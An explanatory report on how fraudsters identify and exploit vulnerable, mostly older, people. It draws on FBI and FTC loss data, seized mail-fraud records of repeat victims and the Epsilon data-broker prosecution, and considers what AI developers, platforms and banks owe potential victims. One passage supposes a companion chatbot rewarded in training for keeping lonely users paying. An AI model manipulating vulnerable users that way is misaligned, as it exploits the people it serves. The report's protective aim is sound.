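# AI-assisted targeting of vulnerable people for fraud, and the duty to protect them

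## What vulnerability profiling is and how it relates to fraud

Vulnerability profiling means inferring from data which people are likely to be vulnerable, whether to exploit them or to protect them. A fraudster does this when he infers from public posts that a woman lives alone and owns her house. A bank does it too when its software flags an elderly customer's sudden run of transfers to strangers so that staff can call and ask about them. Criminals have done this by hand for decades. AI systems can now do much of the reading and sorting for either side, which raises the question of what AI developers, platforms and banks owe the people a fraudster might find this way.

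In 2024 the son or daughter of a Michigan woman in her 70s complained about one such fraudster to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Someone posing as the actor Johnny Depp had kept pressing the woman, through social media, phone calls and messaging services, to send gift cards and wire money to various people. She lost $175,000. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*, adds that the scammers told her to keep the payments secret from her family. An impersonator can find a woman like her by messaging thousands of people and seeing who answers, but profiling lets him identify her before contacting anyone.

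Vulnerability, in this setting, is a lasting or temporary condition or circumstance that makes a person easier to deceive or less able to bear a loss. A person can be vulnerable in only one of these ways. A wealthy man with early dementia may be easy to deceive but able to absorb the loss. A single bad payment may ruin a young parent in debt, even one who is hard to fool. An at-risk user is a person using an AI system or platform who is vulnerable to serious harm there or is being defrauded at the time. The Michigan woman was an at-risk user whenever she opened the app where the Depp impersonator wrote to her.

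### Lasting and passing vulnerability

Cognitive decline is a clear example of a lasting vulnerability. According to research cited by DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) in *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, mild cognitive impairment may weaken financial judgement, especially under the kind of pressure a scam caller applies. Such a condition rarely goes away, so a fraudster who learns of it can exploit it for years.

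Vulnerability from bereavement, debt or a recent fraud is usually temporary. A new widow may be lonely, in sole charge of the household's money for the first time, and waiting for an insurance payment, but all of this may have changed two years later. People in money trouble have a reason to listen to offers that seem to provide a way out. DeLiema and colleagues use the term financial fragility for having little or no emergency money, and cite earlier work in which financially fragile people more often lost money to fake jobs, government grants, advance-fee loans and lotteries.

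A person who has recently been defrauded is vulnerable to another fraud. In a recovery scam, someone posing as a law firm or government official offers to get the victim's lost money back. The FBI Internet Crime Complaint Center's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 10,516 complaints of recovery scams, with $1.4 billion in losses, though that sum may include what the victims lost in the original fraud.

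Data on temporary vulnerability go out of date quickly, so a fraudster needs recent data. A bank that flags a customer as vulnerable after a death in the family may still have the flag in place when the customer is no longer grieving.

Age is a poor stand-in for either kind. DeLiema and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which estimated that 5.4% of older adults fall victim to mass-marketing fraud in a year. The true rate is probably higher, because many victims tell nobody. But even at double the rate, a fraudster or a bank that treated everyone over 60 as a likely victim would be wrong about most of them. Older people may also be at more or less risk than younger people, depending on the type of fraud. Novak reports that in the FTC's complaint data, older people were more than four times as likely as younger ones to report losing money to a fake tech-support call and 48% more likely to report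 losing it in a romance scam, but less likely to report a loss from online shopping fraud.

The amount lost rises steadily with age. The FBI totals work out at about $5,000 per complaint for people in their twenties, $17,700 for those in their forties and $38,500 for those aged 60 and over. Wealth probably explains much of the increase, as Novak notes that baby boomers hold about half of what Americans own. Age seems to be a better guide to how much money someone has to lose than to how easily they can be defrauded.

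There is some evidence that fraudsters seek out older people. DeLiema and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used automated messages to converse with online scammers, who preferred to engage with a persona of an older widow over younger personas. Because the persona was both old and bereaved, the scammers may have been responding to either trait. DeLiema and colleagues call the research inconsistent on whether older people fall victim more often. The US law behind the FTC's annual report on older consumers defines an elder as anyone aged 60 or over, which is convenient for statistics but reveals little about any one person.

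### Offenders, targets and guardians

Routine activity theory helps clarify the roles of the people and companies involved. Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed it in 1979 to explain crime patterns in the United States. In their theory, a crime happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is there to prevent it. They took the supply of offenders more or less as given and looked at everyday routines instead. Crime can rise without more offenders if targets become easier to reach or there are fewer guardians.

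The theory defines a suitable target as one that is valuable, visible, accessible and vulnerable. A confused widower with savings is valuable and vulnerable even if no criminal has heard of him. Profiling makes him visible, and if it also finds his phone number and his late wife's name, it makes him accessible.

DeLiema and colleagues tested the theory on people known to have paid fraudsters. US postal inspectors intercept envelopes sent to addresses where fraud operations collect money, and return the payments to the senders. Using the senders' addresses, the researchers wrote to 4,081 households and received 934 completed surveys. The survey asked how often the person had paid into five kinds of fraud in the past year. People who more often entered sweepstakes, answered unknown callers, stayed on the line with telemarketers and read their advertising mail reported more fraud, as the theory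 predicts. The four habits correlated only weakly with one another, so the scale built from them is rough. Lonely and financially fragile people also reported more fraud.

The survey gave less support to the guardian half of the theory. Neither living with others nor talking often to friends and family made a difference to how often people paid. One likely reason is that guardians can only step in if they know about the fraud, and fraudsters work to hide it, as they did in Michigan. The sample also included only people from households that had already sent money to a fraudster, so it excluded families that had stopped the first payment. The finding therefore applies only to known victims, and relatives may still help prevent a first payment.

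The researchers also found, contrary to their prediction, that people who spent more time online reported less fraud. It would be a mistake to apply this finding to scams in general.

The researchers recruited these people by post, and 84.5% of the replies came back on paper. Among older adults who complain to the FTC, scams now begin most often on social media.

The theory's original guardians were witnesses, security systems and physical barriers. Companies can fill the same role, but what each can do depends on what it sees. An AI developer sees what people ask of its model. A social media platform sees the false Depp open an account and write to dozens of women. A bank sees the payment, which gives it some control over the largest losses. According to Novak, older people reported losing over $1 billion through bank transfers in 2025, more than through any other method. A daughter may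 notice only that her mother has become secretive about her phone. The fraudster benefits because none of them sees the whole fraud.

### AI as a tool against someone, and AI as a service

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, summarise and answer questions. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as web search. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, including its parameters, the numbers that training produces. Its developer can train it to refuse certain requests before release, but cannot monitor or withdraw downloaded copies, and so no longer acts as a guardian in the sense used in routine activity theory.

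A fraudster can use an AI system against a vulnerable person who may appear in the exchange only as a name in a file. In a targeting request, a user asks the system to find, rank or approach people because they are vulnerable, in order to exploit them. The purpose is hard to see because a bereavement charity and a fraudster might both ask, in the same words, for a list of recently widowed homeowners in one county. A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits misuse, such as trained refusal, a filter or account monitoring.

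In other cases, the vulnerable person is the user. She might ask an assistant how to wire money to a man she has never met, or spend her evenings talking to a companion chatbot. The danger can come from an outsider coaching her, or from the service itself if it was rewarded in training for keeping lonely people paying. A refusal would hinder a fraudster who was using the assistant, but it may not protect her, because she can make the transfer without the assistant's help.

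A fraudster can set up a chatbot to pose as a lover or a bank official. The victim is still a third party even though she talks to the AI system directly, because the fraudster controls the system and gives it instructions.

### What older Americans report losing

People aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints with the FBI's complaint centre in 2025, 37% more than in 2024, and reported losing $7.748 billion, 59% more. That is over a third of the $20.9 billion that people of all ages reported. Fake investments accounted for $3.5 billion of the older group's losses and tech-support fraud for another $1 billion. The group's total also includes $568 million from business email compromise, in which criminals trick firms into sending payments. Some of that may be employers' losses that older employees reported.

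The FBI also published, for the first time, a count of older people's complaints that mention AI. There were 3,143, with losses of $352 million. We can learn very little about profiling from this count, because it would include complaints about fake investments that promised AI trading and miss a victim who didn't know that an AI agent had picked her out.

The FTC's figures are lower than the FBI's. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) describes the agency's October 2026 report, in which people aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion in 2025, up from $2.4 billion in 2024 and $600 million in 2020. Only 6% of the older group's loss reports were for more than $100,000, but they made up 70% of the money lost. Adding the FBI and FTC totals could count some losses twice, because a victim can complain to both agencies and the FTC's database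 also includes reports from law enforcement. The FTC figure leaves out many older people who did complain, because only about 46% of fraud reports gave an age.

Some victims never report the fraud, so reported losses understate the total. The FTC estimates that older adults lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025, depending on the method. For 2024, the FTC (2025) estimated $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. The agency says the 2025 range is so wide because it is unclear how many people with large losses don't report them. A few thousand large losses make up most of the reported total, so different assumptions about how many go unreported change the estimate greatly.

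An outside estimate gives some reason to doubt the FTC's highest figure. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) scales up the FBI's complaint data using research on under-reporting, and estimates losses of at least $119 billion for 2024 across all ages. The group's update for 2025, reported in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), is $148.2 billion. If the FTC's highest figure were right, people over 60 would bear the equivalent of four-fifths of that total, compared with a little over a third of the losses in FBI complaints. The comparison is loose, because the Federation counts only online crime and calls its first estimate conservative. Federal agencies have no government-wide estimate of scam losses that could settle the question, and no common definition of a scam, according to GAO, the audit office of the US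 Congress.

Victims are probably least likely to report fraud when it has worked best. In a case from Bitdefender's *Older adults lost billions to scammers last year, FBI warns*, a woman who lost $500,000 ignored investigators' calls and blocked an FBI agent's number. The Michigan complaint came from the victim's child. DeLiema and colleagues surveyed households that had all sent money to a fraudster, yet 34.6% of respondents reported no fraud in the past year. Some of the payments were more than a year old, and someone other than the payer may have filled in the form, but some respondents had probably paid and either did not recognise the fraud or would not report it. Complaint figures are therefore least reliable for people who pay repeatedly, and fraudsters take much of their money from these people.

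## How fraud losses concentrate on repeat and vulnerable victims

Postal fraudsters, like mail-order firms, record who paid, when and how much. US postal inspectors seized the databases of four such operations, and Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023), in *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, merged them to see how often the same people had paid. Because their count comes from the fraudsters' own records, it does not depend on victims remembering or admitting their losses.

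### Four fraudsters' customer records

Two of the operations sold psychic readings under the names Maria Duval and Maria Rochefort. The other two, Fennel-Kern and Data Matrix Inc., promised sweepstakes or lottery prizes to people who first sent a fee. Between 1999 and 2018 the four took $347 million from 1,383,755 people in the United States. The money came in 11,870,085 payments, which averaged about $29.

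Of the people in the records, 62% were repeat victims, meaning they had lost money to fraud more than once. Langton and colleagues call anyone who paid more than 20 times a chronic victim. Chronic victims were about 9% of the total but accounted for $216 million, or 62% of the revenue. The 38% of people who paid once accounted for 3%.

Chronic victims paid $1,771 each on average, about 80 times the $22 that one-time victims paid. Almost all of the difference comes from the number of payments. Chronic victims paid 59 times on average, at about $30 a time. The size of each payment grew much less. People paid the sweepstakes operations $24 the first time and $25 after the twentieth. Payments to the psychics rose from $20 to $32 at the second payment, then only to about $37. These sums are revenue, and the records leave out postage. Since the $22 also had to cover letters to everyone who never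 replied, a one-time victim may have brought in no profit.

A fraudster cannot recognise a chronic victim from a first payment, but each further payment is evidence that the victim is one. The table below is derived from the shares that Langton and colleagues report for each number of payments.

| Payments made so far | Share of all victims who got this far | Share of these who went on to pay more than 20 times |
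|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 9% |
| 2 | 62% | 15% |
| 3 | 47% | 19% |
| 5 | 32% | 28% |
| 11 | 17% | 53% |

A fraudster working this way needs eleven payments before the odds are even. Identifying the 9% before sending any letters would save most of the cost of the search, which makes profiling attractive.

The average gap between payments also shrank, from 201 days between a victim's first and second payments to 20 days once a victim had made more than 20 payments. Some victims were probably drawn in deeper, but the two averages cover different groups. The 201-day average includes everyone who paid at least twice, while the 20-day average includes only chronic victims, who may have paid quickly from the start.

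Names in the merged data were often misspelt or reversed, so the researchers trained matching software on pairs of records they had labelled by hand. The software missed at least 2.9% of true matches and wrongly merged different people in 0.4% of cases, so the figures slightly understate repeat payment. The researchers also had to exclude 2.8 million payments to Data Matrix, worth $49.3 million, that they could not link to a name. The data cover only four operations, a small part of the trade, so someone who paid Maria Duval once may have been paying other fraudsters every month.

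### Age and repeat payment

The psychics asked for dates of birth, supposedly to give a more accurate reading, so ages are available for 960,295 victims. People in their 80s were 15% of this group but made 27% of the payments and suffered 30% of the losses. On average, they lost about 2.4 times as much as the rest of the group. In *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams*, DeLiema and Langton (2021) also looked at the 10,000 people who had paid most often, between 82 and 562 times each. They were 78 years old and lost $4,700 on average.

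The effect of age on the chance of paying again is much smaller. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (DeLiema, Langton and colleagues, 2024) found that victims in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to pay again than victims in their 50s, while those aged 18 to 29 were 24% less likely. The statistical model, described in *Aging and Mass Marketing Fraud* (DeLiema, Langton and colleagues, 2023), compares people who have already paid the same number of times, so the 9% difference applies again after each payment. Over the dozens of payments a chronic victim makes, it could be enough to double losses.

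The databases contain only people who paid, so they can't show whether older people are more likely to pay in the first place. The National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers' Own Records* (2025) concludes that they are, noting that the average victim was 61 at the first payment, but it also acknowledges that the data do not show who received the letters. If the psychics wrote mainly to older people, most of their victims would be old even if a 30-year-old who received a letter was just as likely to pay.

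Surveys of the general public suggest that older people report fraud less often than younger people. *Exploring the Risks and Consequences of Elder Fraud Victimization* (DeLiema, Deevy and colleagues, 2018) cites an FTC survey in which 14.3% of people aged 45 to 54 reported a fraud in 2011, against 6.5% of those aged 75 and over. The paper also analyses three rounds of the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of Americans over 50. Respondents who were younger, male, better educated or depressed reported fraud more often, though no single trait predicted it reliably in every round.

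These findings are compatible. More middle-aged than older people may lose money to fraud in a given year, while older people who do pay are more likely to keep paying. Older victims may also be less willing or able to report what happened.

### How far the pattern holds online

A chronic victim of the four mail operations lost $1,771 over a period of years. The average loss in complaints to the FBI from people aged 60 or over in 2025 was more than 20 times as large. Losses in complaint data are concentrated too, but mostly because a few people lose very large sums. *Financial frauds' victim profiles in developing countries* similarly distinguishes chronic victims, who repeatedly lose small amounts, from people who lose a large amount once or a few times.

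Repeat payments are hard to see in complaint data because a man who wires money to a romance scammer 30 times may file a single complaint that gives only the total. He may well pay as often as a chronic victim of mail fraud, but he probably pays more. A printed letter asks everyone for the same $25, whereas a scammer who chats with him every evening can learn how much money he has and ask for more.

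The age pattern may not hold for online fraud either. Langton and colleagues report that in the postal survey of known victims, only 32% of respondents at addresses that also appeared in the seized databases used the internet often, compared with 51% at addresses with a single known payment. A person who looks like a one-time victim in the mail data may be losing far more online, where the inspectors cannot see it.

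It seems safe to assume that some online victims are worth many times more to a fraudster than others, and that a fraudster gains by finding them. But the factor of 80, the 20-day gap and the advanced age of the victims who paid the most are findings about mail fraud. Testing whether they hold for online fraud would require the financial records of an online operation.

### Which traits go with paying

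Two studies of older Americans give more detail about the people who lose money to fraud. One is the survey of known victims by DeLiema and colleagues. For the 823 respondents aged 60 and over, they estimated how the number of frauds reported in the past year varied with each trait, holding the others constant. Together, the traits accounted for 23% of the variation in that number.

The other is an experiment. For *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), Yu, Mottola and colleagues invented an agency called the US Retirement Protection Task Force and used it to approach 644 people in the Chicago area, whose average age was 85.6. All of them belonged to a long-term study of ageing, so the researchers already had their test scores. In late 2021 the researchers, posing as the agency, sent each person two letters and phoned up to twice. The caller warned of unusual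 activity on the person's file, which supposedly affected Social Security and Medicare benefits, and asked for details to confirm it.

Most participants (441) never spoke to the caller. Another 97 did but were suspicious and gave no information. The remaining 106 (16.4%) went along without scepticism or gave information. About 12% of all participants shared personal details, and nearly 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

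The 16.4% understates how well the approach worked on those it reached, since 52% of the 203 people who spoke to the agent went along. Of the 17 who rang the number in the letter themselves, 12 went along. A real fraudster would also have impersonated a real agency and applied more pressure. But the agent never asked for money, and some people who give an official four digits would balk at buying gift cards.

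In the survey, each extra point on a three-point loneliness scale went with 46% more reported frauds, so the loneliest people reported about twice as many as the least lonely. In the experiment, people who went along with the caller were no lonelier than people who did not. The type of fraud may explain the difference, because a romance scam or a friendly telephone salesman offers company and a call about a benefits file does not.

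Financially fragile people, who doubted that they could find $2,000 in an emergency, reported 30% more frauds than those who could. The experiment included only 27 such people, too few to detect an effect of that size. In the seized records, however, victims in poorer neighbourhoods were less likely to pay repeatedly. Being short of money may make a prize letter more tempting, but it also limits how many times someone can pay.

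People who were more willing to take financial risks reported more frauds. Each step up a five-point scale of willingness was associated with 14% more reported frauds, or about 70% more from the bottom of the scale to the top. People who bought both lottery tickets and scratch cards reported 50% more frauds than people who bought neither. Risk preference made no difference in the experiment, but the fake agency did not offer participants any gamble.

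**Cognitive decline.** The survey did not test cognition. In the experiment, 19 of the 82 people with dementia spoke to the agent, compared with about a third of the others. Fifteen of those 19 went along with him, compared with roughly half of the people without dementia who spoke to him. The numbers are small, but they suggest that dementia can make people less likely to speak to a fraudster and more likely to go along with one if they do. An *Extended editorial* on fraud in an ageing society argues that mild and moderate dementia carry more risk than severe dementia, because people with severe dementia usually have someone else manage their money.

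The evidence linking answering unknown callers to fraud is weaker than one might expect, given how often fraud warnings mention the habit. DeLiema and colleagues combined it with three other habits in a four-point scale, and a one-point rise was associated with 44% more reported frauds. When they tested the habits separately, only entering sweepstakes and staying on the line with telemarketers had a statistically significant effect. Although telephone fraud requires someone to answer, what they do after answering seems to matter more.

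Low awareness of scams distinguished the people who went along in the experiment more clearly than any of these traits. They also scored about 7 points lower out of 100 on financial literacy than those who were suspicious. When the researchers excluded people with dementia, the difference in awareness remained, but the differences in literacy and cognition were no longer statistically significant.

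### What victims report and what they pay

Most of the survey findings above rely on self-reports. In *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared survey answers with the number of envelopes that postal inspectors had intercepted from the same addresses. Only lottery play and willingness to take risks were associated with both more reported frauds and more intercepted payments. Loneliness was associated only with more reported frauds. Less contact with friends and family was associated only with more intercepted payments. This gives some support, which the self-reports did not, to the idea that relatives can act as guardians.

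To count as a victim in a survey, a person must lose money to fraud, realise it, remember it and be willing to say so. A trait such as age can affect any of these steps. Suppose that 12% of people in their 80s and 10% of people in their 50s lose money to fraud in a year. If half of the older victims and three-quarters of the younger ones report it, a survey will find rates of 6% and 7.5%, and fraud will appear to be more common among people in their 50s.

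In the experiment, 6.7% of people who went along with the false agency had previously reported being a victim of fraud, compared with 12.6% of those who were suspicious. The difference could be due to chance. But people who are good at spotting fraud are also good at recognising it afterwards, and some of the others may have lost money without learning why. This could be one reason better-educated people report more fraud in the Health and Retirement Study.

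Intercepted envelopes are also an imperfect measure, because they cover only fraud by post and only payments to addresses the inspectors have identified. Much of the interception depended on one contractor at New York's JFK airport, and the count fell whenever that job was vacant.

### Susceptibility or exposure

People may pay fraudsters repeatedly because they are unusually susceptible, or because their first payment puts them on a victim list, which fraudsters trade to find likely payers. If these lists are the main cause, removing people from them should reduce their losses. If susceptibility is the main cause, new fraudsters who reach the same people will often succeed too.

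The payment records alone cannot show why the rate of repeat payment rises with each payment. In the seized databases, 62% of victims paid a second time, 76% of those paid a third time and 81% of those a fourth. The rate could rise because each payment brings more letters, even if everyone started out equally susceptible. It could also rise without anyone changing, because less susceptible people drop out. For example, if half of first-time payers always had a 20% chance of paying again and the other half always had a 90% chance, 55% would pay a second time, 77% of those a third time and 87% of those a fourth.

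There is better evidence that people differ from the start. Yu and colleagues approached everyone in their experiment in much the same way, whether or not they were on anyone's list, and those who went along still differed from the others in scam awareness. *Addressing the Challenge of Chronic Fraud Victimization* (2021), an interview study by the FINRA Foundation, the investor-education arm of the US brokerage industry's regulator, hypothesizes that chronic victims are chronically susceptible because of circumstances such as bereavement, isolation or cognitive decline. One woman said her husband, a successful scientist, became more determined to prove his sweepstakes win was real the longer it went on. The researchers chose their interviewees because of what had happened to them, so the study cannot show how many people in similar circumstances never pay.

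Some evidence for the role of exposure comes from victims themselves. Langton and colleagues interviewed three former victims and two adult children of victims. Most described three to five fraudulent letters a day, and those who had stopped replying said that fewer soon came. One recalled that a fraudster gave up after one or two unanswered letters. Five interviews is a small sample, but the account is plausible because a fraudster has little reason to keep paying postage on someone who doesn't reply. *Who's at Risk and Why?* (Hu, Andrade and Chen, 2025) reports that, in a panel of 8,151 Chinese adults aged 57 and over, people with earlier experience of fraud were later exposed to more of it and lost more.

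From 2021 to 2023, postal inspectors identified the 2,857 addresses in the main sample. About 70% of them also appeared in the seized databases, though all four operations had closed by 2018, so other fraudsters had evidently found the same households. This fits both explanations, since those fraudsters may have bought the addresses, or they may have written to millions of people and heard back from the same few.

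Fraud can also make a person more vulnerable. According to *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, a systematic review, some victims withdraw from other people out of shame and lost trust, and the harm is greater after repeated fraud. A chronic victim may therefore be lonely partly because of the fraud, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate loneliness that contributed to fraud from loneliness that resulted from it.

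Susceptibility probably determines who keeps paying, and the lists fraudsters use probably increase how often those people are contacted. Nobody has measured how much each contributes. To do so, researchers would need a fraudster's records of both letters sent and payments received.

### Predicting individual victims

A bank or a doctor might want to identify likely fraud victims with a questionnaire before they lose anything, but many tests of such questionnaires are weak because they measure people after the fraud. Ueno, Arakawa and colleagues (2022), in *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults*, found that 56 victims scored higher on a nine-question vulnerability scale than 99 people who had never been victims. But the victims had already been to the police before they were tested, and the experience may have changed their answers to questions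 about strangers and telephone calls.

Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, tested whether people's views of their own financial vulnerability predicted later fraud. Participants in the Health and Retirement Study answered six questions about their vulnerability in 2018, and the survey asked in 2022 whether they had been victims of fraud. Of the 304 people with usable answers, 19 reported a fraud that had happened since the first interview. Each extra point on the vulnerability scale, which runs from 6 to 18, was associated with 62% higher odds of fraud. Age, sex, education and income did not predict it.

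The scale is only somewhat better than guessing. Given one later victim and one non-victim, it would rank the victim as more vulnerable about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers treated the top third of scores as a warning, the scale flagged 96 people, of whom 12 later reported fraud and 84 did not, or seven false positives for every correct warning. It also missed 7 of the 19 victims. With so few cases, the true share of victims it would catch could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

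The main obstacle to predicting who will be defrauded is that few people are victims. Only 6.25% of this sample reported fraud, so even a moderately accurate scale mostly flags people who will not be defrauded. In the full 2022 survey, 10.2% of respondents reported a fraud in the previous five years, up from 5.0% in 2008. At that higher rate, about one in five of the scale's warnings would be correct.

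A past payment to a fraudster predicts further losses much better than a vulnerability questionnaire does. Of the people in the top third of the vulnerability scale, 13% reported a fraud over roughly four years. When Langton and colleagues tracked intercepted mail during a trial of mailed warnings, someone at 29% of the addresses with several known payments sent money to a fraudster again within four months, compared with 7% of the addresses with only one. A fraudster looking for people likely to pay therefore learns more from another fraudster's customer records than from any list of old or lonely people.

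## How fraudsters built and bought lists of likely victims

Mail fraudsters knew that someone who has paid once is likely to pay again, so they kept the names of people who paid and traded them as victim lists, often called "sucker lists". A fraudster could compile a list of past victims from his own mail, but to find strangers who were likely to pay, he needed data on much of the country. Some large marketing companies searched their data for such people and sold him the results.

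### From first payment to victim list

The Maria Duval letters show how a name gained value. In the USPS podcast episode *How Postal Inspectors Cracked the Largest Fraud Scheme in U.S. History*, postal inspector Clayton Gerber explains that the fraudsters bought their initial list of names from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. Everyone on the list got the first of about 150 letters. Anyone who sent money, usually $40 by Gerber's account, got the second, and so on. A firm on Long Island opened the envelopes, took out the cash and recorded whatever the victims had written. Later letters asked for a date and place of birth, which the fraudsters then used in the next "reading".

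Gerber estimates offhand that 2 or 3% of people answered the first letter, and that 70 or 80% of those answered the second. In the seized databases of the four mail operations, only 62% of victims ever paid a second time, but even that rate is enough to make the fraud profitable. Suppose a letter costs 50 cents to print and post, and a first payment averages $20, as it did for the psychics in those databases. A thousand letters cost $500. If 25 people answer, they send $500, so the fraudster breaks even and has a list of 25 people who paid. Sending each of them four more letters costs $50. If 62% pay again, at the psychics' average of $32 for a second payment, he takes in about $500.

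He would pay for a better starting list because if 5% of the people on it answered instead of 2.5%, the first thousand letters would bring in $1,000 and 50 names.

A fraudster can also make money from the names he has collected. In the mailing trade, the owner of a list usually rents it out for a single use, and the renter keeps the names of those who reply. Each reply therefore puts a person on another list, and someone who has answered both a psychic and a sweepstakes is more likely to fall for the next fraud than someone who has answered only one.

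Gerber visited a man outside Philadelphia who had paid $40 for every Duval letter he received, so he would have looked like an excellent customer in the fraudsters' records. He had hung Duval's picture all along his hallway and wore a rope around his waist because he couldn't afford a belt. He couldn't pay for his medicine either, and had nearly lost his home.

### Recovery scams

A list of past victims is also useful to a recovery scammer, who charges victims a fee on the pretence of recovering their money. If the list names the original fraud and the amount lost, he can quote both to sound like an investigator. He can also reach people who would throw away another prize letter. A woman who has realised that a psychic cheated her may ignore other psychics but be very willing to hear from a supposed lawyer who says he has found her money.

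Genuine compensation can look much the same to the recipient. In 2021 the marketing company Epsilon Data Management, which had sold names to fraudsters, agreed to fund repayments to their victims. A claims administrator contacted the victims directly, which they had no reason to expect. One woman told Gerber's team that a cheque for about $3,400 had come when she badly needed it.

The clearest difference is that Epsilon had to pay the cost of administering the claims, whereas a recovery scammer demands payment before the victim gets any money back. Under the federal Telemarketing Sales Rule, anyone who offers by phone to recover lost money must wait until seven business days after the victim has received the money before taking payment, with an exception for licensed attorneys. Scammers ignore the rule, but a relative or bank clerk who knows about it has a simple way to recognise them.

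### What Epsilon sold

Epsilon was one of the largest marketing companies in the world. Its data business, one of five divisions, had about 2,000 clients at any time. Epsilon's crime is unusually well documented because the company signed a *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with the Department of Justice. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file a charge and later drop it if the company keeps to the terms. Epsilon admitted that between July 2008 and July 2017 its Direct to Consumer Unit sold data on more than 30 million consumers to clients engaged in mail fraud. Far fewer people than that will have paid the fraudsters anything. The unit brought in about 1% of Epsilon's revenue.

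Epsilon sold modelled lists. A client generally paid a fee and handed over records of its existing customers. Epsilon analysed these together with other clients' records, mostly from the same industry, to identify which of 100 million households were likely to respond to the client's letters. Models of this kind usually find patterns in past buyers' purchases and donations that set them apart from everyone else, then score other households by how closely they match those patterns. The client buys the names with the highest scores.

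Such a model predicts only how likely a household is to answer a certain sort of letter, and it needs no measure of loneliness or confusion. But if a letter tells thousands of people that each has won the same jackpot, the people who send the fee are mostly those who believe it, and a model built on their records will identify more people like them. Epsilon's staff called them "opportunity seekers", and the company admitted that they were frequently elderly and vulnerable. An ordinary marketing model had in effect profiled people by vulnerability, years before anyone could have used a language model to do so. Advertising systems that learn who responds can end up doing the same.

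Some of the data came from other fraudsters. The rest came from legitimate businesses, non-profits and charities, including some with many elderly customers and members. Charity records were probably useful because people who post small cheques to good causes have shown that they open their mail and send money in response. The fraudsters' records also helped Epsilon build models for its honest clients. A charity that shared its donor file may have unknowingly exposed its donors to fraud, and may also have received names selected partly using records of fraud victims' payments.

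Epsilon could also have seen what was happening to the people whose names it sold. According to the Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data*, one client bought nearly 100 lists and took more than $23.7 million from over 218,000 people. More than 12,000 of them, or about 5%, paid over 20 times, which makes them chronic victims. Epsilon's data contained these repeat payments. In a marketing database, repeat payments mark someone as a valuable customer, but anyone at Epsilon could have used them to find the chronic victims and warn them or stop selling their names.

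### What the staff knew

New clients generally gave Epsilon samples of the letters they meant to send, so its staff could read the frauds. Much of the evidence about what staff thought of the letters is in the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2022) of Robert Reger and David Lytle. Reger helped set up the unit and later oversaw it as a senior vice president, and Lytle recruited its clients. An indictment contains allegations, but a jury later convicted both men, and Epsilon had already admitted several of the same exchanges.

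Around 2010, prosecutors allege, a colleague told Reger he was worried about the false claims in an astrology client's letters. Reger replied that if he dropped the account, someone else in the unit would take it over. The indictment calls this client D.R.C. It was probably the Maria Duval operation, since federal courts shut down both in late 2014. Less than a year later, Lytle was offering another potential client names modelled from D.R.C.'s victim lists. Prosecutors say Epsilon sold D.R.C. data on more than 2 million consumers, while the company had admitted to hundreds of thousands.

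In September 2016 the unit learned that the authorities had acted against many of its clients and similar businesses. Reger wrote of one man named in a press release, "We all knew he was crooked." Within a month Lytle had helped to sign a new sweepstakes client. Its representative was a man whose business, according to a note Lytle wrote in 2012, used a "designated convict", someone whose name went on the mailing permits so that he would take the blame if the police came.

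The unit signed another sweepstakes client in April 2017. Lytle pointed out that the client used Gmail addresses and a private mailbox, and claimed 178,000 customers although its corporate name was less than 60 days old. He told his colleagues to be careful, apparently meaning that they should not let the client run up a large unpaid bill in case someone shut it down. When the client stopped mailing in July, he guessed that the first letters had earned too little, adding, "Or they went to jail. It's all the same." The client soon came back for more data, and the unit arranged for it to receive another 24,000 names.

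### The settlement and the convictions

Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million, made up of $127.5 million for victims and a $22.5 million criminal penalty. Prosecutors accepted a penalty below the sentencing guidelines' range of $30 million to $60 million because the company had cooperated. Epsilon also closed the unit and parted with the employees it knew to be involved. The advertising group Publicis had bought Epsilon in 2019, after the list sales ended, and AARP's *Big Data Firm Helped Fraudsters Pull Off Sweepstakes, Astrology Scams* reports that the previous owner, Alliance Data Systems, covered the costs. By 2024 the victims' fund had returned $122 million to more than 200,000 people, or roughly $600 each.

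In May 2024 a federal jury in Colorado found Reger and Lytle guilty of conspiracy and of multiple counts of mail and wire fraud. The judge sentenced Reger to ten years in prison and Lytle to four. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Senior Executive and Former Sales Manager Convicted of Selling Data*, the jury found that both men knew fraudsters were getting the data, and that Reger specifically intended to defraud the victims. Epsilon could have used the same model to choose the same names and sold them to an honest mail-order firm without committing this crime.

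Both men appealed. Konieczny (2026), in *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions*, reports that at the January 2026 hearing the judges questioned the conspiracy case against Epsilon's former business manager, the job Lytle had held. The verdicts may therefore not have fully settled how much a salesman must know about his client's fraud before he becomes part of it.

Other companies sold lists too. In June 2021 the Department of Justice (2021) asked a court to approve an agreement with KBM Group, another marketing company, similar to the one with Epsilon. KBM also had to admit the facts and accept responsibility. Macromark, a Connecticut firm that arranged list rentals between mailers, had pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud the year before.

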